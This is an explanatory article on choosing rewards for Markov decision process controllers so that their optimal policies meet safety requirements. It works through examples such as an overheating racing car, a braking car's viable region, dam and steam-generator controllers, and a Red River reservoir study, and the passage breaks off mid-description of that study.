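# Matching rewards to safety requirements in Markov decision process control

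## Background: Markov decision processes, rewards and what "optimal" means

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of step-by-step control. At each step, the system is in some state and a controller picks an action. The system then moves to a next state, with probabilities that depend on the current state and the action, and the controller receives a numerical reward. A computer can use the model to find the rule for choosing actions that collects the most reward on average. Engineers have applied this method to many problems, including inventory control, telecommunications protocols and mobile robots.

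Operators rarely judge a finished system by its reward. They care how often it breaks down and how much it produces between breakdowns, and the policy that maximizes the reward can do badly on both. Matching rewards to safety requirements means choosing a reward whose optimal policy avoids this, and checking the result.

The theory of MDPs dates from the 1950s. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, report that many experts regard Shapley's paper on stochastic games as the first study of MDPs, since an MDP is a stochastic game with a single player. Bellman developed dynamic programming, the family of methods that solves MDPs, and a book by Howard began their systematic study. The theory was motivated by a common difficulty in planning, which is that the decision with the largest immediate profit may be a poor one once its effect on the future is counted.

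### A car that can overheat

A small example comes from *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Note 4* (2018), lecture notes from the University of California, Berkeley. A racing car is cool, warm or overheated, and at each step it can drive slowly or fast. Driving fast earns twice the reward of driving slowly but heats the engine. An overheated car stops for good and earns no further reward.

| State | Action | Next state (probability) | Reward |
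|---|---|---|---|
| cool | slow | cool (1) | 1 |
| cool | fast | cool (0.5) or warm (0.5) | 2 |
| warm | slow | cool (0.5) or warm (0.5) | 1 |
| warm | fast | overheated (1) | −10 |

"Markov" means that the probabilities in the third column are assumed to depend only on the present state and action. The states must therefore record any history that affects those probabilities. If a car that had been warm for an hour were more likely to overheat than one that had just become warm, the designer would have to split "warm" into two states.

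A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The simplest policies fix one action for each state. The car has four such policies, because it can still act in two states and has two actions in each. More complex policies can choose actions at random or depend on everything that has happened so far.

The return of a run is the sum of its rewards. For the car, a plain sum is useless. Slow driving for ever earns an infinite total, and so does a policy of driving fast whenever the engine is cool and slowly whenever it is warm, so the totals cannot rank the two. One remedy is a finite horizon, which ends the count after a fixed number of steps; the best action can then depend on how many steps remain. The other is a discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1 by which a reward loses weight for each step of delay:

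$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \gamma^3 R_3 + \dots$$

If no single reward exceeds $R_{\max}$, no return exceeds $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The Berkeley notes set $\gamma = 0.5$, which keeps every return for the car at or below 4. This setting gives very little weight to distant rewards. A breakdown ten steps away, with a reward of −10, adds only $-10 \times 0.5^{10} \approx -0.01$ to the current return. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds about −9.

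### Computing the best policy

The value function, $V^*$, gives for each state the best expected return obtainable from there. It satisfies the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')\bigr]$$

Here $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, and $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for that step. The square bracket contains the reward for one step plus the discounted value of the next state. The sum averages this over the possible next states, and the maximum selects the action with the highest average. If there are finitely many states and actions and $\gamma$ is below 1, the value function is the only set of values that satisfies the equation in every state.

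Since $V^*$ stands on both sides, the equation does not hand over the answer directly. Value iteration gets there by repetition. It starts with a value of 0 for every state, puts these values into the right-hand side, takes the results as new values, and goes round again. After the first round the car has a value of 2 when cool (the reward for one fast step) and 1 when warm (the reward for one slow step). The second round for the cool state runs as follows:

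- slow: $1 \times [1 + 0.5 \times 2] = 2$
- fast: $0.5 \times [2 + 0.5 \times 2] + 0.5 \times [2 + 0.5 \times 1] = 2.75$

The new value is the larger figure, 2.75. For the warm state, slow driving gives 1.75 and fast driving gives −10, so the new value is 1.75. In further rounds, the cool state's value rises to 3.125, then 3.3125, and approaches 3.5, while the warm state's value approaches 2.5. The error in the cool state's value is 1.5 after one round, then 0.75, then 0.375. In general, each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, which is why far-sighted problems take longer to solve. At $\gamma = 0.99$, halving the error can take about 69 rounds.

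To read off a policy, the designer chooses the action that attains the maximum in each state. The car should go fast when cool and slow when warm. The first round already gives these choices, long before the values settle, and *Introduction to Artificial Intelligence Note 4* notes that policies generally settle sooner than values do. A related method, policy iteration, exploits this by computing the exact values of one policy, using them to improve the policy, and repeating until the policy stops changing.

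### What "optimal" covers

For a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1, value iteration converges to $V^*$ from any starting values, and the policy derived from $V^*$ is optimal. Feinberg and Shwartz define an optimal policy as one that matches the best that any policy can achieve, including policies that randomise or remember the whole history. No such policy can earn a cool car more than 3.5 on average.

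But the same definition makes a policy optimal only for a given criterion. Written out in full, the guarantee is that no policy has a higher expected return *for this reward, this discount factor, this horizon and this model*. It does not extend to any quantity that the reward leaves uncounted. The car is small enough to show this for all four of its simple policies, each starting from a cool engine with $\gamma = 0.5$:

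| When cool | When warm | Expected return | Chance of ever overheating | Long-run share of steps spent warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fast | slow | 3.5 | 0 | one half |
| slow | slow | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| slow | fast | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| fast | fast | −0.67 | 1 | none: the run ends after 3 steps on average |

Suppose the mechanics find that warm running wears out the engine, and ask that the car spend no more than a tenth of its time warm. The optimal policy spends half of its time warm, while two policies with a much lower return meet the request perfectly. The computation would not have revealed this problem, because the reward accounts for warmth only through the income it puts at risk. This column also doesn't show a difference between the two policies with a return of 2. If the engine starts warm, one of them cools it down and the other destroys it at once.

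Columns like the last two can be computed for any policy, whatever the reward. Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker (2022), in *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy*, explain that fixing the policy makes the system purely random, so the probability of any event can be calculated from the model. Probabilistic model checking is the automatic checking of such models against precisely stated requirements. In one of their examples, a robot crosses a grid of six locations, one of them a hazard, to reach a goal. Its moves are unreliable (in one location a move east succeeds with probability 0.6 and otherwise leaves the robot where it was). Kwiatkowska and colleagues ask for the highest probability of reaching the goal without entering the hazard and, separately, for the lowest expected number of steps to the goal, and the best policies for these two questions need not be the same. They can also add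 a separate tally to the model that counts visits to the hazard, and ask whether the expected count over the first 20 steps is at most 1.5 under every possible policy.

A reviewer who has the model and the policy can compute the failure rate without looking at the reward. Finding a policy that does well on several such measures at once is harder. Feinberg and Shwartz note that classical dynamic programming applies only where there is a single suitable objective, and that it usually cannot directly solve constrained MDPs, which limit one quantity while maximising another. A designer who wants to use value iteration therefore has to combine everything that matters into a single reward for each step.

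### Wrong reward, wrong model, wrong search

When a computed controller misbehaves, the fault can lie in any of these places. The operators may not be able to tell which from the outside, because they see an overheated car in each case.

A reward error is a mismatch between the specified rewards and what the operators want. Suppose the designer gives a reward of 2 for fast driving in every state and forgets to penalize a breakdown. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the omission does no harm. Overheating ends the run, so a warm car gets a return of 2 by driving fast and 2.5 by driving slowly and continuing. Below $\gamma = 0.4$, however, future rewards are discounted so heavily that the optimal policy overheats the car the first time it becomes warm. This policy is still optimal for the reward and discount factor that the designer supplied.

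In a model error, the model's transition probabilities differ from those of the real machine. If slow driving in a warm car actually causes overheating once in a hundred steps, the policy with a computed failure probability of 0 will destroy the engine after about 200 steps on average. Engineers can correct this kind of error by comparing the model with records of how the machine behaves.

A search error occurs when the computer fails to find the optimum. The car example can be solved with a few lines of arithmetic, but backgammon has about $10^{20}$ states, and at a million states per second a single round of value iteration would take about three million years. For problems of that size designers use approximations, including policies learned by trial and error, and the resulting policy's return may be well below the best possible.

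More computing power reduces search errors, and better data reduce model errors. Neither corrects a reward error, and both can make its effects worse, because a policy closer to the optimum of a bad reward may also be closer to behaviour that nobody wanted. The cleanest way to study the reward is therefore to assume that the model is right and the search exact, and ask what can still go wrong. Given requirements that the operators can measure, how can a designer choose a reward, including the discount factor, whose optimal policy meets them, and how can a reviewer tell whether it does? Part of the answer depends only on the machine, specifically on which states it must never enter (the failure set) and from which states some policy can keep it out of them forever (the viable region).

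A plant's safety specification sets limits and failure rates, but the solver that computes its controller takes a reward. Control engineers therefore need a reward that matches the specification. In practice, they often find one by trial and error. They compute a policy, watch what it does, judge it by criteria that are not in the reward, adjust the reward values and start again.

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend, came to the same question separately, and they speak of an agent and its environment where engineers speak of a controller and a plant. Anca Dragan, who moved into alignment from robotics, recalls in the talk *Optimized Misalignment* that she did not worry about objectives at first because the robots did not work. A robot meant to pick up an object without hitting anything would hit things and fail to pick up the object.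 Failures of search and modelling were large enough to hide whatever was wrong with the reward. In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, she describes how researchers later stopped simply writing down objectives and hoping for the best, and began to learn the reward from human feedback. A policy computed from a learned reward is still at best optimal for that reward, which can be as wrong as a handwritten one. Engineers have an advantage here because many of their models are small enough to solve exactly, so they can rule out search errors and examine the reward by itself.

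## Writing down the operational criteria and computing the safe region

A designer needs something to compare a reward with, so the first step is to state every requirement in terms of the machine's behavior, without mentioning reward. Berducci and Grosu (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, do this for a cart that balances a pole while driving along a track under a hanging obstacle. The cart must reach a target in bounded time and never run off either end of the track. The pole must never fall or touch the obstacle, and it should stay close to upright as often as possible. Anyone with a recording of a run could check these requirements without knowing how the controller works.

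Requirements can conflict, so they also need an order of importance. A perfectly upright pole would hit the obstacle, so the cart can only get past by tilting it. Berducci and Grosu rank safety first, reaching the target second and comfort last, so the cart tilts the pole to reach the target safely.

It also helps to measure how badly a run breaks a requirement. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe how the company nuTonomy specified the behaviour of its self-driving cars. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, they advise counting the time the car spends above it. A rule that only recorded whether the car ever exceeded the limit would treat one second of speeding the same as ten minutes.

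### From requirement to formula

A requirement that uses a word such as "rarely" has to be written as a formula before anyone can check it against a model. In the table, $F$ is the set of states that the requirement forbids, $c$ is a cost counted at each step, and $C$ is a random quantity, such as the electricity demand that a grid fails to meet in a day.

| Form | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
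| Limit at every step | $P(s_t \in F) \le \delta$ for every $t$ | In any given hour, the risk of excess pressure is at most 0.1% |
| Limit on the whole run | $P(s_t \in F \text{ for some } t \le N) \le \delta$ | The risk of any excess pressure within 1,000 hours is at most 5% |
| Long-run average | $\lim_{N\to\infty} \frac{1}{N}\, E\bigl[\sum_{t<N} c(s_t,a_t)\bigr] \le d$ | The racing car spends at most a tenth of its time warm |
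| Worst case | $s_t \notin F$ for every $t$ and every listed disturbance | The vehicle stops in time on every road surface in the specification |
| Tail measure | $\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.95}(C) \le d$ | On the worst 5% of days, unmet demand averages at most 20 MWh |

A limit on the risk at each step can allow a much higher risk over a whole run. Suppose that a plant has a 0.1% risk of excess pressure in each hour, independently of the other hours. The chance of 1,000 hours without an incident is $0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$, so the risk over the whole run is about 63%. If the hours are not independent, the risk over the run can be anywhere from 0.1% to 100%. It is 0.1% if one plant in a thousand has a faulty valve that causes excess pressure in every hour and the other plants never have excess pressure. It is 100% if every run has excess pressure in exactly one hour, with each hour equally likely.

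Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, argue that for tasks of finite length it is generally more meaningful to limit the risk of the whole run, which they call a joint chance constraint. A designer can guarantee this limit by limiting the risk at each step, because the risk over a run never exceeds the sum of the risks at its steps. Dividing a 5% limit evenly over 1,000 hours, for example, allows a risk of 0.005% per hour. Schmid and colleagues note that this approach is conservative, especially for long runs.

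Under a joint limit, a run fails the first time it enters a forbidden state, and later violations make no difference. The optimal policy therefore depends on whether the run has been safe so far, and Schmid and colleagues add a yes-or-no entry to the state to record this. After a failure, the optimal policy minimizes cost, however many further violations result. Operators who care how long the plant stays outside its limits need a separate criterion that measures that time.

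Averages hide how failures cluster. A grid that fails to meet demand in 0.1% of hours may have about nine separate bad hours a year, or one nine-hour blackout. Khojaste, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Averse Markov Decision Processes*, argue that raising the penalty for unmet demand does not fully deal with this, because it misses the complexity of rare extreme losses and of consecutive outages. For the extreme losses they use conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at the 95% level is the average over the worst 5% of outcomes:

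$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\beta(C) = \min_\eta \left\{ \eta + \frac{1}{1-\beta}\, E\bigl[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\bigr] \right\}$$

Two hypothetical grids each leave an average of 2.4 MWh of demand unmet per day. The northern grid falls short by 10 MWh on 24% of days. The southern grid falls short by 10 MWh on 4% of days and by 200 MWh on 1%. The northern grid's CVaR at the 95% level is 10 MWh, since it falls short by that amount on each of its worst 5% of days. The southern grid's CVaR is $(0.04 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 200)/0.05 = 48$ MWh.

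Khojaste and colleagues tested policies for gas-fired plants that back up offshore wind, in simulations covering 17 years. As they increased the weight on the tail, the grid left less demand unmet but cost more to run. Their CVaR applies to the cost of a single hour, so nine bad hours in a row count the same as nine scattered ones. They treat consecutive outages separately. Anyone writing a tail criterion has to specify whether it concerns the worst hours, days or runs.

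A worst-case criterion needs no probabilities, but the designer has to decide which disturbances the machine must survive. If the designer includes everything that could physically happen, there may be no policy that meets the criterion.

### States that are already lost

Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) explain in *Safe Value Functions* why checking at each step that the system is outside the failure set is not enough. Some states outside that set lead only to failure. The viable region, also called the viability kernel, excludes these states.

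One example is a car driving towards a fixed obstacle, with its distance measured in cells and its speed in cells per step. In each step, the car moves forward by its current speed, and the controller then lowers the speed by 1, keeps it or raises it by 1, staying between 0 and 3. The car has crashed if its distance is 0 or less. With distances from 1 to 8 and four possible speeds, there are 32 states in which the car has not crashed.

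The algorithm for the viable region starts from the set $K_0$ of all non-failure states. It removes every state that has no action certain to keep the system in the set, and repeats this until nothing changes:

$$K_{n+1} = \{\, s \in K_n : \text{for some action, every possible next state is in } K_n \,\}$$

For the car, it runs as follows:

- Round 1 removes the six states in which the car covers its whole remaining distance in the next step, such as distance 2 at speed 2.
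- Round 2 removes distance 3 at speed 2, and distances 4 and 5 at speed 3. From distance 3 at speed 2, for example, the car arrives at distance 1 with a speed of at least 1, and round 1 removed all such states.
- Round 3 removes distance 6 at speed 3, from which even full braking leads to distance 3 at speed 2.
- Round 4 removes nothing, so the algorithm stops with 22 viable states.

In the table below, a tick marks a viable state and a number gives the round that removed a lost one.

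| Speed | Distance 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 1 | 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | ✓ | ✓ |

A car at distance 6 and speed 3 has not yet hit the obstacle, but no controller can prevent the crash. Full braking takes it to distance 3, then to distance 1, and then into the obstacle. Each number in the table is the number of steps for which braking can delay the crash. The largest, 3, is the car's time to failure, which affects how large a failure penalty has to be.

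A controller that only avoids crashing in the next step will allow a car at distance 8 and speed 2 to accelerate, which takes it to the lost state at distance 6. Braking or keeping the same speed would be safe. At distance 7 and speed 3, only braking is safe. *Beyond Basins of Attraction* (Heim and Spröwitz, 2018) uses a version of the algorithm that removes state-action pairs, so it produces the list of safe actions as well as the region. Whatever reward is used to produce a policy, the policy must choose only from this list to avoid failure from every viable state.

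The same problem arose with real miniature race cars. Liniger and Lygeros (2017), in *Real-Time Control for Autonomous Racing Based on Viability Theory*, started from a controller that compared short paths that stayed on the track and picked the one with the most progress. The chosen path often ended in a state from which no further path stayed on the track. Restricting the planner to the viable region prevented this, as long as the planner's model was accurate. It also made planning faster by leaving fewer paths to consider, although computing the region beforehand took considerable work.

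On a finite grid the algorithm always stops, since every round except the last removes at least one state. Stopping it early is unsafe because the set can still contain lost states, as the braking car's set does after round 1, when four remain. *Viability Kernel for Ecosystem Management Models* (2009) describes these intermediate sets as approximations from above, which contain the whole viable region and possibly more.

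Rounding causes a similar error. Real distances and speeds are continuous and rarely fall exactly on a grid point. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) warns that a region computed on a finite grid may therefore include unsafe states. Liniger and Lygeros treat the rounding error as an opponent that always picks the worst value. The resulting region is smaller but lies inside the true one, and in their tests it led to safer driving and slightly slower laps. Grids also become unmanageable as the number of state variables grows. According to Heim and Spröwitz, faster methods for particular classes of system generally reach 6 to 10 dimensions.

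### When the brakes sometimes slip

Suppose the brakes slip one time in ten, leaving the speed unchanged for that step. A moving car could then slip at every step until it hits the obstacle. This is very unlikely from a long way off but never impossible, so the algorithm removes every state in which the car is moving. Only the eight states with speed 0 remain. That region is correct for the criterion "certain never to crash", but it is useless for driving because a car kept inside it can never move.

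The alternative is to compute the highest probability of staying safe from each state. For a run of $N$ steps, Schmid and colleagues give a calculation that works backwards from the end. At the end, $V_N(s)$ is 1 for a safe state and 0 for a failure. At each earlier step, failures keep the value 0 and every other state gets

$$V_k(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\, V_{k+1}(s')$$

This is the Bellman equation without rewards or discounting. Its solution gives one action for each state and step. *A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) proves that policies that use randomness or history cannot achieve a higher probability of safety.

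For a car at distance 6 and speed 2, the best action is to brake. If the brakes hold, the car arrives at distance 4 with speed 1, where its chance of staying safe is 0.999. If they slip, it arrives at distance 4 with speed 2, where the chance is 0.81. The car's overall chance of staying safe is therefore $0.9 \times 0.999 + 0.1 \times 0.81 \approx 0.980$. The same calculation for every state gives the following values. They apply to runs of eight or more steps, because by then every car has either crashed or stopped, and a stopped car can stay where it is.

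| Speed | Distance 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 | >0.999 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.891 | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.998 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.802 |

The safe region now depends on how much risk the operators accept. If they require a 99% chance of never crashing, it has 15 states. At 70%, it has 22, the same states as with perfect brakes.

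Omidi, Petrik and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Safety Guarantee for Stochastic Control Systems Using Average Reward MDPs*, compute these regions with an ordinary MDP. The reward is 1 for every step in a permitted state and 0 otherwise, and a system that leaves the permitted states can never return. The policy maximizes the long-run average reward. A run that stays safe forever averages 1, while a run that fails averages 0 because its finitely many 1s are followed by endless 0s. The expected average is therefore the probability of never failing, and a state belongs to the region for confidence level $\alpha$ exactly when its highest expected average is at least $\alpha$. For the car at distance 4 and speed 2, that value is 0.81.

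A standard linear program computes these averages without a discount factor. Omidi and colleagues compared it with an earlier method that uses discounting, and the boundary of the earlier method's safe set moved when they changed the discount rate. One of their test systems, similar to the braking car, has a position between 0 and 4 and a speed between −3 and 3, and the controller sets the acceleration. Its safe region grew only slightly as they lowered the required confidence. The safe region for an inverted pendulum nearly doubled as the confidence fell towards 40%. In such a system, relaxing the requirement slightly may give the operators a much larger safe region.

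Omidi and colleagues estimated each transition from 100 simulated steps, but an outcome with a probability of 1% has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 tries. A state with a computed safety of 1 may therefore still carry some risk. Requiring safety over an infinite horizon is also very demanding. As Schmid and colleagues point out, the probability of staying safe forever is zero under mild assumptions about the system. If a plant has a one-in-a-million risk of failure in every hour and can never be switched off, it will eventually fail, and its safe region is empty at every confidence level above zero. The braking car avoids this problem because it can stop, and the test systems avoid it because their disturbances are limited in size. For most plants, a requirement that covers a fixed period, such as a year or the time between inspections, is more useful.

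### Regions that no policy can hold

Operators usually want to do more than avoid failure. The intended safe region is the set of states in which they want to keep the system, and it often includes a margin. Suppose the braking car's brakes work perfectly again, and its operators want it to stay at least three cells from the obstacle. They write this down as "distance 3 or more, at any speed", which covers 24 states.

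No policy can keep the car in this region from all 24 of its states. Starting the algorithm from these states, instead of from all non-failure states, leaves 14: those with distances of at least 3 at speed 0, at least 4 at speed 1 and at least 6 at speed 2, and none at speed 3. From five of the ten removed states, a crash is certain. From the other five, the car can avoid the obstacle but cannot keep its margin. For example, from distance 8 and speed 3, full braking brings it to rest at distance 2.

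If the designer tests a policy against the original 24 states, ten of them will produce violations whatever the reward. Raising the penalty, as a designer who mistakes this for a reward error might do, won't stop the violations and may make the policy worse in states where it was working well. The remedy is to change the specification, for instance by limiting the speed to 2 and requiring more distance at higher speeds, or to fit better brakes.

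Probability requirements need the same check. If the operators want a 95% chance of never crashing from distance 5 at speed 2, but the brakes slip one time in ten, no policy can achieve more than 89.1%. Schmid and colleagues recommend computing this maximum before looking for a policy that balances cost and safety. They also recommend checking whether the lowest-cost policy is already safe enough.

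Even a well-chosen safe region does not specify what the system should do if it ends up outside it. Censi and colleagues tested a car travelling at 9.5 m/s when two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in its own lane and one in the opposite lane. With braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed $9.5^2/(2 \times 3.5) \approx 12.9$ metres to stop, so a crash was unavoidable. When their rules treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to slow down before hitting the other vehicle. When the rules gave priority to avoiding collisions for which the car would be at fault, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving against the traffic. A rule that only prohibited collisions could not have distinguished between these outcomes, so Censi and colleagues measure the severity of a violation.

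### The number of requirements

Berducci and Grosu write that realistic driving applications involve more than 200 requirements. The figure comes from Censi and colleagues, who estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare cases such as not scaring farm animals. The software that nuTonomy used had about 15 rules and covered a limited range of driving conditions. Censi and colleagues expected to sort the full set into about a dozen groups by priority. They considered only the priority of human safety to be settled, and argued that regulators should decide some of the others after public debate.

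Two hundred requirements form nearly 20,000 pairs, and any pair may conflict. Checking each requirement separately will not reveal these conflicts. The braking car can meet either the requirement never to hit the obstacle or the requirement never to stop, but if the algorithm starts from the states that satisfy both, it removes all of them.

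## How a reward encodes criteria, and when its optimal policy fails them

A reward gives each step a single number, so it fixes in advance how much of one requirement the controller should give up for another. Designers often set these trade-offs without noticing, but a reviewer can recover them by comparing the numbers the reward assigns.

### Reading the rewards of power-industry controllers

Reyes, Sucar and colleagues (2020), in *Planning Under Uncertainty Applications in Power Plants Using Factored Markov Decision Processes*, describe a controller for a hydroelectric dam with three gates. One gate lets water into the reservoir, one releases it through the turbine, and one releases it without generating electricity. The model has 24 states, which combine eight water levels with three intensities of rain. The reward depends only on the level:

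| Water level | Reward per step | Loss compared with the best level |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum operating level | −50 | 150 |
| Maximum operating level | 100 | 0 |
| Maximum extraordinary level | 0 | 100 |
| Top | −100 | 200 |

The last column matters most because adding the same amount to all four rewards would not change the optimal policy. On this scale, three steps at the top of the dam lose as much reward as four at the minimum level.

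The rewards also determine how much risk is worth taking. A certain step at the extraordinary level earns 0, and an even chance of the best level or the top also earns 0 on average. Counting that step alone, it is therefore worth accepting any chance of reaching the top below 50% to avoid the extraordinary level, and a chance of up to 75% to avoid the minimum level. These limits follow from the four round numbers in the table, but engineers who see the top as a danger to people downstream would hardly choose them deliberately.

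The reward contains no term for electricity. *Open Questions for Building Optimal Operation Policies for Dam Management* (Reyes, Ibargüengoytia and colleagues, 2015), which introduced the model, lists how each combination of gates affects the water level. Closing all three gates has the same effect as opening the inflow and the turbine together: the level stays the same in dry weather, rises by one step in moderate rain and rises by two in heavy rain. The two actions therefore have the same return, although only the second generates power. In a dry-weather example in the paper, the computed policy closes all three gates, so the turbine does not run.

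The 2020 paper also covers a steam generator. Exhaust from a gas turbine heats water, a drum separates the steam from the water, and the steam drives a second turbine. A recommended operating curve relates drum pressure to steam flow. States on the curve earn a positive reward, and all others earn a negative one. If the reward is the same everywhere on the curve, a plant at low output does as well as one at full output. A slight deviation also receives the same penalty per step as a dangerous pressure if the penalty is uniform off the curve.

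Reyes and colleagues later changed this reward to maximize power generation under safe conditions in the drum. They also added the valve positions to the state and increased the number of actions from five to nine. They report a smoother policy, but because they made all three changes together, it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the reward.

The rate at which a reward trades one criterion against another can differ between two versions of the same task. The paper's third application is a robot that inspects an electrical substation. In one version, each step in the riskiest high-voltage zones carries a penalty of 100 and each step in an inspection area gives a reward of 10. In another version, the penalty and the reward are both 300. The experiments used a discount factor of 0.9, so staying in an inspection area forever gives a total discounted reward of 100 in the first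 version and 3,000 in the second.

Suppose one high-voltage cell lies directly between the robot and an inspection area, and the robot's moves always succeed. In the first version, crossing the cell never increases the robot's total reward, because the area's reward is no larger than the penalty for crossing. In the second, crossing yields more total reward than going around whenever the detour takes at least two extra steps.

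Some rewards imply a failure rate. In the model of gas-fired backup for offshore wind by Khojaste and colleagues, generating a megawatt-hour costs \$0.10 whether or not anyone needs it, and failing to supply one costs \$3. An extra megawatt-hour is worth generating only if the chance of needing it is above 0.10/3, or about 3.3%. Leaving aside the size of the generators and the time they take to change output, the cheapest policy allows a risk of shortage of up to 3.3% in any hour, which could mean 290 hours of shortage a year. Limiting shortages to three hours a year would require a shortage cost of around \$290 per megawatt-hour.

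### Testing a policy with its own reward

Reyes and colleagues judged their policies by utility, which is the expected return computed from the same reward. In one simulation, a dam started at the minimum level with no rain. Its utility rose from 428 to 588 after one step and to 771, the highest possible value, after two. For the steam generator, human operators ran a simulated plant at three loads while the controller recommended actions. At medium load, utility generally rose when the operators followed the recommendations and stayed the same or fell when they did not.

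The steam test provides some evidence about the model, because good advice might have lowered the utility if the simulated plant had responded differently from the model. But neither test could expose a reward error, because a policy that is optimal for a bad reward also scores well on that reward. Finding such an error would require measuring quantities outside the reward, such as the electricity the dam generated or the number of days that water stood at the top.

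A second limitation of the dam simulation was that Reyes and colleagues took the most probable next state at each step as the one that occurred. In their model, heavy rain has an 80% chance of raising the level of a dam with closed gates by two steps, and the simulation leaves out the other 20%. If the most probable outcome had an 80% chance at each of the 20 steps, the simulated run would have a probability of only $0.8^{20} \approx 1.2\%$. Every repetition from the same start produces the same run, so a rare overflow could never appear.

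There is also a puzzle about the discount factor. Reyes and colleagues report in the 2015 paper that they used a discount value of 1, at which 20 steps at the best level would earn 2,000. The highest utility they report is 771.2321, and this matches 14 steps at the best level with a discount factor of 0.9:

$$100 \times \frac{1-0.9^{14}}{1-0.9} = 771.2321$$

The solver almost certainly used a discount factor of 0.9. At that setting, a step with the water at the top of the dam 20 steps from now has 12% of its full weight. A reviewer who relied on the stated value would greatly overestimate how much floods far in the future matter to the policy.

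### A plant with two settings

A small example shows the effect of the discount factor. A plant has a careful setting, which produces 1 unit per step and never fails, and a push setting, which produces 2 units per step but fails with probability 0.01 at each step. A failure incurs a penalty $p$ and ends the run. The reward is the output minus any penalty.

With a discount factor of 0.95, running carefully for ever is worth $1/(1-0.95) = 20$. Pushing for ever has a value $V$ that satisfies

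$$V = 2 - 0.01p + 0.95 \times 0.99\,V, \qquad\text{so}\qquad V = \frac{2-0.01p}{0.0595}$$

The two values are equal at $p = 81$. For any smaller penalty, the optimal policy is to push at every step. Mixing the two settings cannot do better, because the choice is the same at every step until the plant fails.

At $p = 50$, pushing is worth 25.2 and is therefore optimal, but it gives the plant a $1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$ chance of failing within 100 steps. Pushing would be worth 40 if it carried no risk. The output lost after a failure lowers this by 6.4, and the penalty lowers it by only 8.4 because failures usually come late, when discounting has shrunk the penalty.

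The threshold changes a great deal with the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Value of careful running | Pushing is optimal for penalties below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 91 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 81 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 |

With a penalty of 50, the plant will probably fail within 100 steps if the discount factor is 0.95, but will never fail if it is 0.99. A designer who thinks of the discount factor as a setting that helps the solver converge could raise or lower it without realizing that this affects safety.

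The high discount factor protects the plant only because a failure ends all future output. If a crew could restart the plant immediately after a failure, with the same penalty, the threshold would be 100 at every discount factor. The reward for each step would not change, so a reviewer has to know what the model assumes happens after a failure.

Operators would compare the settings by other measures, none of which involves the penalty or the discount factor:

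| Criterion | Careful | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output over 100 steps | 100 | 126.8 |
| Expected output over 200 steps | 200 | 173.2 |
| Chance of producing less than 100 units in 100 steps | 0 | 39% |
| Chance of failing within 100 steps | 0 | 63% |

Pushing gives the highest expected output over 100 steps, but careful running produces more on average over 160 steps or more. If the operators allow at most a 5% chance of failure within 100 steps, they can push only a little.

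The penalty of 50 may be exactly what a repair costs, measured in units of output. The operators may have set the 5% limit for reasons other than the cost of repairs, such as the risk of injury or of losing their licence. In that case, every number in the reward is accurate, but the optimal policy still breaks the limit by a wide margin.

### A harsh flood penalty on the Red River

Raising the penalty above 81 would stop the plant from pushing, but a very harsh penalty does not always make a policy safe. Quinn, Reed and colleagues (2017) describe a counterexample in *Rival framings*. They computed operating policies for the four largest reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, upstream of Hanoi, where the dikes are 13.4 metres high. Full reservoirs generate more electricity, because the water falls from a greater height, but emptier ones have more room to absorb a flood.

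Quinn and colleagues wrote four versions of the problem, with different measures of flooding, power production and water shortage. For each version, they used a search algorithm to find a range of policies that make different compromises between the measures, rather than combining the measures into a single reward.

They intended the first version to be extremely cautious. It used a daily flood penalty that Vietnam's flood and storm committee had suggested. The penalty is zero for water levels in Hanoi up to 6 metres and rises steadily to 75,000 at 11.25 metres. Above that, it follows a fourth-power polynomial, so levels near the top of the dikes incur very large penalties. The algorithm averaged the penalty over each of 50 simulated 20-year sequences of river flow and minimized the worst average.

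The second version measured the highest water level of each year. The 100-year flood, the level that the river exceeded in only 1% of 1,000 simulated years, had to stay below the top of the dikes. Above 11.25 metres, this measure increased in proportion to the height of the water. The second version also included the average time the river took to fall back below 6 metres.

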